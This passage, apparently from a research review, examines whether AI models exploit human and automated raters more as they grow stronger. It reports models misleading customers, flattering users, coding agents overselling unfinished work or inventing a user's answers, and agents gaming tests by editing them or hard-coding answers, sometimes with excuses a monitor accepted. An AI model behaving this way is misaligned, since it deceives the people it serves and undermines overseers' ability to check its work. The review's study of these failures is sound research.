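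The simulated customer rated the second chatbot after a simulated outcome. That outcome did not depend on what the chatbot had told the customer, so the chatbot could not get a better rating by raising false hopes.

The 200 human participants described earlier used the finished chatbots and rated them twice, the second time after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. The first chatbot's average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5, while the second's barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71. On a scale from −1 to 1, the first chatbot's later rating is about −0.18, close to its true utility of −0.16. Participants could judge the service well once they knew the outcome. The setting was artificial, though, with ten scenarios, a short menu of questions, and replies that the researchers had generated in advance.

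Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined what chatbots trained on immediate ratings say about a product. For the cheapest product in each scenario, they varied the information the chatbot had about the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often the chatbot said the product had that feature.

| | Llama 2 7B, before → after training | Llama 3 8B, before → after training |
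|---|---|---|
| Chatbot knew that the feature was absent | 18.8% → 70.9% | 11.8% → 67.9% |
| Chatbot had no information about the feature | 22.3% → 79.1% | 20.9% → 84.5% |

False claims rose most when the chatbot had no information, which fits the pattern in the story experiments, but they also became common when it had the correct information. Estimates of the models' internal beliefs suggest that training weakened the link between those beliefs and the models' claims more than it made the beliefs less accurate. Being able to give the right answer is therefore not enough to keep a model honest. The right answer must also be rated at least as highly as a misleading one, and it may not be if, for example, a customer is disappointed to hear that the cheapest television lacks 8K resolution.

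The table also covers two generations of model. Llama 3 made fewer false claims than Llama 2 before training, but training increased them more. The increase for Llama 3 was 56 points when the feature was absent and 64 when the chatbot had no information, compared with 52 and 57 for Llama 2. This slightly supports the exploitation prediction, but with two models of similar size, differences this small could easily come from the details of training.

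Satisfaction also rose after training, with more than 80% of responses receiving a perfect rating, an increase of 48%. An AI judge found increases of 57.8% in paltering (using true statements to mislead), 55.6% in unverified claims, 39.8% in empty rhetoric and 26.8% in vague "weasel words". On two sets of questions outside the shop, the increases were only about 4% to 10%, so most of the effect was specific to the training setting.

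These language figures are weaker evidence than the false claims about products. People who labelled the same kinds of language agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, although the AI judge matched their majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time. The researchers could check a claim about screen resolution against the product's listed features, without relying on such judgements.

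When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to think step by step before answering, empty rhetoric rose by 20.9% and paltering (misleading people with true statements) rose by 11.5%.

### Persuasion in models of different sizes

The best evidence on how people respond to models of very different sizes comes from research on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed the issue with one of 19 language models instructed to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement, in percentage points, between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

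The researchers gave open models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters the same conversational training to isolate the effect of size. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining made these models 1.8 points more persuasive. A higher share of the larger models' claims were also accurate. Greater scale improved both persuasiveness, which the exploitation prediction depends on, and accuracy, which actually helps people.

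Among models that companies had trained further by their own methods, the relation between scale and persuasiveness was too weak to distinguish from zero. Further training mattered more than scale. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues would expect a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

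| What changed | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the pretraining compute, with the same further training | +1.8 points | Higher |
| Later version of GPT-4o instead of the earlier one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| A reward model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Model learned to imitate persuasive conversations (open models) | No clear effect | +4.9 points |

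The experiment in the third row is the closest to training on ratings, because a reward model selected replies for their predicted effect on people. The loss of accuracy was real but small. The second row shows a much larger loss between two releases of one product, which greater scale cannot explain. Newer and larger models were not reliably more accurate. GPT-3.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than that of GPT-4.5, which came out more than two years later.

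Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across conditions. When instructed to rely on facts and evidence, the later GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

False claims did not in themselves seem to make the model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the 405-billion-parameter Llama model to make up information, its inaccurate claims became slightly more common, but it was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a side effect of saying so much than a cause of the persuasion. They could still widen the gap between rated and actual helpfulness if raters reward the amount of evidence and have no time to check it.

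These experiments do not measure approval of wrong answers. Participants reported their opinions on political questions, most of which have no right answer, and did not judge whether the model was correct. The models were also told to persuade, so their success shows what stronger models can do on request. The exploitation prediction is about what models learn to do without being asked.

### The missing comparison across generations

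A search found no 2026 study in which people judge wrong answers from successive generations of models. The closest study is *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), which analyzes Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. A typical model from the end of that period would score about 78% against a typical model from the beginning. But voters were no more satisfied, calling both answers bad in 19.4% of votes at the start and 20.6% at the end.

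The same paper followed 2,231 pairs of models that did not change. Within the same pair, the share of votes that both answers were bad rose steadily, which the paper's title attributes to rising standards. Stricter raters may approve fewer wrong answers, but they may also reject more right ones. The votes cannot show which happened because they don't include a measure of correctness.

Approval rates from different years are hard to compare, because a fall might mean only that raters had become harder to please. Researchers could avoid this problem by having one group of raters judge old and new models during the same weeks, using the untrained controls and large samples described earlier. The result would depend on what help the raters had, since people who can use an AI model to check an answer may catch mistakes that the raters in Wen and colleagues' study missed.

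## What users' ratings of deployed assistants show

People who use AI assistants rate answers to their own questions, and some rate them after acting on the advice. These ratings are easy to collect in large numbers. But the users, tasks and models can all change from one month to the next, so a trend in the ratings can have many causes.

### Conversations that users liked

In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three co-authors published *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows whether harm followed.

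One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest. On false beliefs, for example, a reply that leaves a mistaken statistic uncorrected counts as mild, and one that confirms a delusion about a government plot counts as severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
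| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments that aren't the user's own | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions against the user's values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates are rough because the test of the model's grades was lenient. The grades fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a grader that always answered "mild" would fail that test only on severe conversations.

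To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues graded a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of potential, conversations graded moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Users had usually asked for what they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?". Some may have been glad to hand over a decision and no worse off. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

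The pattern partly reversed when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgment. These conversations received far fewer thumbs-up than average. Some users sent a romantic interest or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then wrote that they regretted it instantly. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret.

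The reversal resembles the shopping experiment, in which ratings fell once buyers learned what they had bought. The evidence here is weaker because these users did not rate the same conversation twice. Graders also used regret as one of the signs for picking these conversations, which partly explains the low ratings. The exception for false beliefs is more informative because it suggests that even ratings given later can fail to reflect an error that users have not discovered.

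### Whether a reward model shares users' taste

Users' approval of these replies would matter more if the reward models used in training also scored them highly. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 invented conversations, chosen from 3,600 for how readily they drew disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each conversation. A reward model of about Sonnet's size, trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, then picked the best from increasingly large samples of those replies.

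Harder selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. This reward model therefore did not favor such replies as strongly as raw user feedback would suggest, but it did little to discourage them either. Choosing the best of 32 replies applies only light optimization pressure, equivalent to a KL divergence of about 2.5, and reinforcement learning usually applies more. The AI grader was also inconsistent, sometimes classifying two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

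### Why the rate may have risen

Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 but stayed below 10%. It rose most sharply around June 2025, roughly when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were released, as might happen if stronger models had learned to please users at the users' expense. But the share rose over several months rather than jumping at the release, so the new models probably don't explain all of the increase.

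Risky topics became more common in the feedback data during the same period, which would raise the overall rate even if Claude behaved as before. In the December sample, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software. But the rate also rose within the risky topics, so the change in topics cannot explain the whole increase.

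The users may have changed as well. More of them showed signs of vulnerability, such as a personal crisis. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether more of the people leaving feedback were vulnerable or whether people had become more willing to confide in Claude.

Better models can produce such a rise by giving people less to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, 600 of them to complain about plain failures such as broken code, and 20 of the 1,000 have disempowerment potential, a rate of 2%. If a better model cuts the complaints to 200 and nothing else changes, the same 20 conversations are now among 600, and the rate is 3.3%. This can also happen within a single topic, so the rise within risky topics does not rule out this explanation.

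Anthropic also reports that sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, has declined from one generation of its models to the next. Sycophancy could fall while disempowerment potential rises, since disempowerment potential depends on what users ask for as well as on how Claude replies. People may delegate more decisions to a model that gives better advice. The rise in disempowerment potential is therefore nearly as likely under the intent-inference prediction as under the exploitation prediction.

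### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattering version of GPT-4o shows how user approval can mislead a developer. OpenAI released it over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the flattery was clearly a problem, and staff changed the system prompt that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, newer data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. The new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks seemed reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because users sometimes prefer agreement, and in theory, training on that preference makes the model agree with them more. OpenAI also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

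None of the automated tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The trial with a small group of users relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These reflect much the same kind of judgment that had helped to shape the model, so the trial was unlikely to expose a fault in that judgment. Expert testers disliked the change in tone, but none of them explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

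OpenAI then committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when user trials go well. It added tests for flattery, promised to give expert testers' views more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. The volunteer trials might not have caught the April problem, because the users who tried that update before its release liked it.

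A single episode like this is weak evidence of a trend. The versions before and after the update were both GPT-4o and differed mainly in how OpenAI had trained them, so the case is better evidence about rewards than about capability. To learn whether ratings mislead developers more often about stronger models, researchers would need to know how many updates to weaker and stronger models had the same fault, including updates where nobody noticed it.

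### Developers who felt faster than they were

It is easier to check whether an assistant saves time than whether it gives good advice. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They completed 246 tasks on projects where they had an average of five years' experience, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

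Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had cut their time by roughly 20%, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points. This directly measures the gap between felt and actual help, but it does not show that the models had learned to exploit anyone. Directing an AI may feel like less work than writing the code, even when it takes longer.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 (METR, 2026). It used newer tools and included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

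| | Change in time per task with AI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Actual help had probably increased, but METR regards these figures as very weak evidence of how much. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

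Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI would save 60% of the time on half of them and 10% on the others. The true average saving is 35%. If the developer keeps half of the tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 27%. Losing the developers keenest on AI has a similar effect. Times also became harder to record, because some people worked on something else while an agent was running.

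Meanwhile, people's impressions of AI had become more favourable. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, equivalent to 67% less time per task. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people also use AI for low-priority work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard.

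The 67% from the survey cannot soundly be compared with the 18% from the second trial, although the 49-point gap between them is wider than the 40 points of 2025. The people and questions differed, and so did who chose to take part. The trial lost many of the developers who expected most from AI, which lowers measured help. The survey may have attracted such people, since only about 2% of those METR emailed replied, and that would raise felt help. Both biases would make the gap look wider than it is. METR knew of no study other than its 2025 trial that had measured felt and actual help in the same people, so nobody can say whether the gap has narrowed.

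Other estimates of actual help depend on assumptions that are hard to check. METR (2026) had an AI judge estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 coding transcripts from seven of its own staff would have taken without AI. Estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, which the researcher treats as a loose upper limit on the real gain. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concludes from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if each line was as good and as concise as before. That would make the survey's answers about value look fairly accurate, at least for Anthropic, but others at METR reject Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

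Seven of the survey's respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's employees reported smaller gains than any other group. METR weakly favors the explanation that these employees knew about the earlier overestimates and corrected for them. If so, people can get better at rating AI help without any change in the model.

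### What coding agents said about their own work

A developer who does not inspect every change has to rely on the coding agent's report of what it did. In August 2026, the AI research group Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions. Most came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own staff. Transluce used Claude Opus 5 to judge whether the agent had oversold its work, that is, whether its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the record supported. An agent that reported passing tests without having run them would count, even if it later corrected itself.

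The judge found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and rated 1.8% severe. A case was severe if the misconduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, for example if the false report covered untested code that had gone live. A second AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe verdict before it became final.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each and recorded these choices as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from. In a much milder case, an agent listed a new link in a website's sidebar under "Verified working", although a login page had kept it from seeing the sidebar.

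*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites these sessions as evidence that cheating is not limited to tests. The severe cases support this, but many of the sessions in the 34.7% look more like carelessness. Transluce also did not measure how many users believed the false reports, so the overselling rate shows how often users had reason to overrate the work but not how much they overrated it.

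Stronger models seem to oversell less:

| Model | SWE-chat sessions | Sessions with overselling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37 | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 101 | 54.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 487 | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 166 | 34.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3,741 | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 17.4% |

Transluce warns against comparing models this way, because people used them for different tasks. The figure for Opus 4.7 is also based on only eight cases of overselling. The rate in sessions by Transluce's own staff was 5.7%, a sixth of the rate in SWE-chat. That gap is larger than the one between models in the table, where the highest rate is less than four times the lowest, so differences in users and tasks could easily explain the trend.

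Even a real fall in the overselling rate could fit both predictions, because a stronger model has fewer failed sessions to oversell. Telling the predictions apart would require the overselling rate among failed sessions alone.

### When the tasks change along with the models

People give new models different work. Anthropic found that over seven months, the share of sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while the estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25%. Suppose an agent oversells in 50% of debugging sessions and 20% of others. If debugging falls from 40% of sessions to 20%, the overall rate of overselling drops from 32% to 26%, even though the agent has not changed.

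The datasets that researchers study also change. Between April and September 2026, *SWE-chat* (2026) grew from 205 software projects to 707, and the share of its sessions that used Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%. Its score for agents' coding efficiency rose from 44.3% to 59.4%, but these totals don't show how much of the rise came from better agents and how much from different projects.

Researchers can adjust for factors they have recorded, as Sharma and colleagues did by looking within topics. But transcripts seldom show how hard a task was or how much the user already trusted the model. Researchers also cannot separate the effects of a release's new abilities from those of its new training by collecting more conversations. Data from deployed assistants are therefore better for finding out which errors users reward, which requires data from only one period, than for measuring whether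 the gap grows with capability.

Giving every model the same tasks removes some of these problems. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) ran 14 combinations of model and agent software through six small coding scenarios, three times each. Most never passed off a shortcut as finished work. They differed much more when a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Claude Code and three of the models never silently went along in any of their six replies, while OpenAI's Codex did in all six. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in Google's own software and in all six in another program, so part of the behaviour came from the software around the model.

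Such small tests can miss rare behaviour. An agent that takes no dishonest shortcut in 12 independent runs could still take one up to 22% of the time. Researchers would need about 165 runs per model to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of behaviour as rare as the severe overselling Transluce found.

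## Coding tests with a hidden measure of success

Coding benchmarks give every agent the same tasks, which avoids one problem with data from deployed assistants. Some also use hidden tests to check whether a program that passes the visible tests works. The visible pass rate stands for rated helpfulness and the hidden pass rate for actual helpfulness, so an agent that passes 98% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones has a gap of 28 percentage points.

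### Results from SpecBench

SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues released in May 2026, applies this method to 30 large programming tasks. The smallest, a parser for a common data format, takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest, an operating-system kernel, takes about 110,000. On average, a task has 59 visible tests, which check features one at a time, and 93 hidden tests, which check features in combination. A reference program passes both sets on every task, so a perfect score is possible. In about 2,000 runs, the researchers tested OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and an open-source agent called OpenCode with several other models.

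Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that stronger models tended to have smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores. Every model still had a gap, and Claude Code's was between 43 and 48 points even though it ran Opus 4.6, a strong model. MMLU is a crude measure of programming ability, and the agents ran in different software, which may account for some of the differences between models.

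The gap grew with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of ways features can interact, which rises much faster than the number of visible tests. The long tasks have about nine times as much code as the short ones but almost the same number of visible tests (54 and 53 on average), so part of the growth may come from having fewer tests per line of code rather than from length itself.

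Longer searches did not reliably narrow the gap between visible and hidden test scores. In these experiments, an outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its work, and two of the three search methods favoured whichever version did best on the visible tests. The typical gap never closed, and in several settings the worst gaps widened as the search went on. In one run, the agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But the search selected another version, which looked up stored answers to the visible tests and passed 97% of them but none of the hidden ones.

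### Weak programming or exploited tests?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models have smaller gaps because they are better at inferring the design that the specification and tests imply. This is the intent-inference prediction applied to software. But an honest failure to make the features work together would produce the same gap.

The near-perfect visible scores make it hard to rule this out. If every model passes almost all the visible tests, the gap is roughly 100% minus the hidden score, or 40 points for a model that passes 60% of the hidden tests and 15 points for one that passes 85%. The smaller gaps found in stronger models then show little more than that these models write better programs, which both predictions imply.

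The agents also had little need to guess what users wanted, because the specification stated that users would combine the features. On one database task, an agent wrote separate code for joining tables and grouping rows, and the grouping code could not find columns that the join had added. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate. They found that deliberate exploits were rare, and that weaker models more often failed in this way.

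A gap can arise even under close human supervision. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written with continuous human guidance and a standard suite of more than 900 programs to check its work. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible C compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures occurred because it accepted invalid programs, an error the standard suite had never tested for.

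Reading the code helps separate honest failures from exploits. In EvilGenie, a benchmark of shorter problems, Gabor and colleagues examined 14 programs that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. They classified seven as reward hacking and three as rules of thumb that did not solve the whole problem. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Some faulty programs passed both the visible and hidden tests, including three by Claude that used a rule of thumb.

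Another approach is to let the agent see tests that combine features. If it could already write a working program but was aiming only at the visible tests, its gap should shrink. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. The agent apparently had the skill for the database task and needed only better tests to aim for, while the compiler was probably too difficult. Repeating this with weak and strong models would show whether the balance between the two causes of the gap changes with capability.

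Researchers could also have each agent do the task once with the visible tests and once from the specification alone. The figures below are invented.

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible score | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden score after working with the visible tests | 50% | 70% |
| Gap | 50 points | 30 points |
| Hidden score after working from the specification alone | 50% | 85% |
| Hidden score lost by aiming at the visible tests | 0 points | 15 points |

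The strong agent has the smaller gap, but it loses 15 points by aiming at the visible tests, while the weak agent loses none. A real experiment would probably understate this loss, because visible tests also help an agent find honest mistakes.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) ran a similar comparison at Microsoft. They asked two agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a library that other programmers could reuse. The 222 tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In some runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones failed, but could not read the test code.

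Without the tests, the agents delivered a real but incomplete library in all six runs, passing between 148 and 189 tests. When they had the tests, the agents passed 221 or 222 in 11 of 12 runs. But in seven of those 11, the agent had built at least one major function directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was unused or missing. When the researchers disabled an unused resizing function in one library, all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they disabled the same function in a library that the page did use, 12 of the 29 failed.

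Lack of skill does not explain this well, since the same agents built real libraries when they had no tests to aim at. Hidden tests are also a limited measure, because even tests whose code the agent never saw gave near-perfect scores to work that did not meet the request. The experiment covers only one task and two strong agents, so it cannot show whether the gap grows or shrinks as models become more capable.

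### Tasks that no honest program can pass

In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating, however well it programs. Zhong and colleagues altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in open-source software, and 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The table shows how often five models cheated on SWE-bench tasks with one altered test, even though the prompt discouraged cheating.

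| Model | Tasks on which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

GPT-5 did best on the original tasks and cheated most on the impossible ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7, which is older and less capable. The difference between GPT-5 and o3 also depends on how the task is altered. When two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks and o3 on 49%.

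Skill affects this measure too, but in the opposite direction from SpecBench. ImpossibleBench counts only successful cheating, so a model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest. Suppose two models each try to cheat on 60% of tasks, but the weaker one succeeds in half of its attempts and the stronger one in 95%. Their recorded rates would be 30% and 57%, although they are equally willing to cheat. Models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, which is some evidence of this effect. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a project before it can find a shortcut. The effect is probably smaller for Claude models, which mostly cheated by editing the tests, since that takes little skill.

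Much of the cheating stopped when models had clearer instructions or an approved way to give up. On contest problems with contradictory tests, replacing a looser prompt with the strictest one cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from more than 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, which are larger, the strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent stop and ask for human help on these tasks reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. This suggests that GPT-5 often cheated for lack of an acceptable alternative.

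Some of the shortcuts would also fool a second rater. AI monitors that read the agents' transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 made a change that contradicted the task and said it was for compatibility with older software, and the monitor accepted this explanation.

Later results do not settle whether stronger models cheat more. *Reward Hacking* summarises Anthropic's results on its own set of impossible coding problems, where Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of problems and Claude Opus 4.6 on 45%. A prompt that discouraged cheating lowered the rates to 20% and 37.5% respectively. The newer model cheated less and responded more to the instruction, as the intent-inference prediction implies, but Anthropic may also have trained it specifically not to cheat.

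By contrast, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 runs on impossible coding tasks. It had never endorsed a shortcut when the researchers asked it about 200 written dilemmas. Three models in the study cheated in 264 runs, and they clearly explained to the user that the test and the task conflicted in only 27% of those. GPT-5.6 could evidently recognise that a shortcut was wrong and still take one, so its cheating does not look like a failure to understand what people want.

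### Tasks with both an honest route and a shortcut

EvilGenie uses 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and puts the visible tests in a folder that the agent can edit. Gabor and colleagues hold back 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten. A legitimate solution can pass the tests for 145 problems. The other nine are ambiguous, because the tests contain mistakes or accept only one of several correct answers.

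| Agent | Reward hacking on the 145 clear problems | Reward hacking on the 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 22.2% |

All three agents cheated far more often when honest work was unlikely to pass. The figures in the last column represent only four, three and two problems, too few to rank the agents reliably. The figures also leave out rules of thumb that handled only some cases, which Claude Code used on 20.7% of the clear problems.

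In a separate comparison of ten models, Gabor and colleagues found no significant overall trend in reward hacking over time, but it became less common among Anthropic's reasoning models as those models improved. They warn that the reward hacking may merely have moved to harder tasks.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides some evidence on this question by testing 13 models as agents on tasks such as processing data, analysing logs and speeding up programs. Every task has an honest solution, but the agent can also skip steps, find answers in nearby files or tamper with the grading. Thaman tested the models on standard tasks and on harder versions with the same shortcuts. Successful honest work took a median of 12 actions on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. The table shows six of the models.

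| Model | Success on standard tasks | Exploits on standard tasks | Exploits on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models exploited the harder tasks more often, so a low rate on easy tasks can understate a model's tendency to cheat. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 still cheated much less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the harder tasks. Harder tasks brought back only a little of the cheating, so the decline among Claude models is less likely to be just an effect of easy tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across eight models and 20 tasks. More models tended to cheat on harder tasks, but Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost no cheating once the researchers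 excluded one behaviour that was probably ordinary engineering.

In Thaman's results, capability alone explains little of the variation in how often models cheated. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded almost equally often, but only o3 cheated on the standard tasks. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and cheating was only about 0.26.

Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but developers then trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero cheated 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for V3, while its success rate was only 3.4 percentage points higher. Because the two models also differ in the rest of their later training, Thaman describes the result as strong evidence of an association rather than a clean test of reinforcement learning.

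To study longer tasks, Thaman also joined up to seven steps into a chain. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose sharply at five and then levelled off. The fifth step is the first that the agent cannot check for itself, so the jump may reflect the loss of feedback rather than the length of the chain. Each model also attempted just five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at five steps represents only about five chains out of 65.

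The opportunity to cheat also had a large effect. When Thaman restricted file access and checked each step more strictly, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while success hardly changed.

### Why the benchmarks seem to disagree

Rogero calls the evidence on capability and reward hacking mixed, citing SpecBench and ImpossibleBench as opposing results. Much of this conflict arises because an honest program can pass the tests in SpecBench but not in ImpossibleBench. A stronger agent can close its gap in SpecBench by writing a better program. In ImpossibleBench, extra skill can only help it cheat more successfully or recognise that it should stop. A model could therefore improve on SpecBench and get worse on ImpossibleBench without any change in its willingness to cheat.

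Whether honest success is possible also affects how often models cheat. The strongest evidence is from comparisons within a single benchmark, such as the ambiguous problems in EvilGenie and the harder tasks in Thaman's benchmark. But the possibility of honest success cannot explain the whole pattern. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of SWE-bench tasks with one altered test but on only 2.9% of contest problems altered in the same way, although no honest program could pass either. It also cheated on 44% of EvilGenie's ambiguous problems, which come from the same contest collection. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hard-code an alternative correct answer than a wrong one.

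*BAITBENCH* (2026) is a clearer exception. It planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and the seven agents it tested took them at rates from 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) to 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6). These rates are as high as those on many impossible tasks. A reminder to keep the results valid lowered the average by only about six points. Agents cheated much less often (16.3%) on a classification task whose data contained no signal to learn from, so honest work had little chance of a good score. The low cheating rates of newer Claude models in EvilGenie and Thaman's benchmark therefore do not hold for every kind of work.

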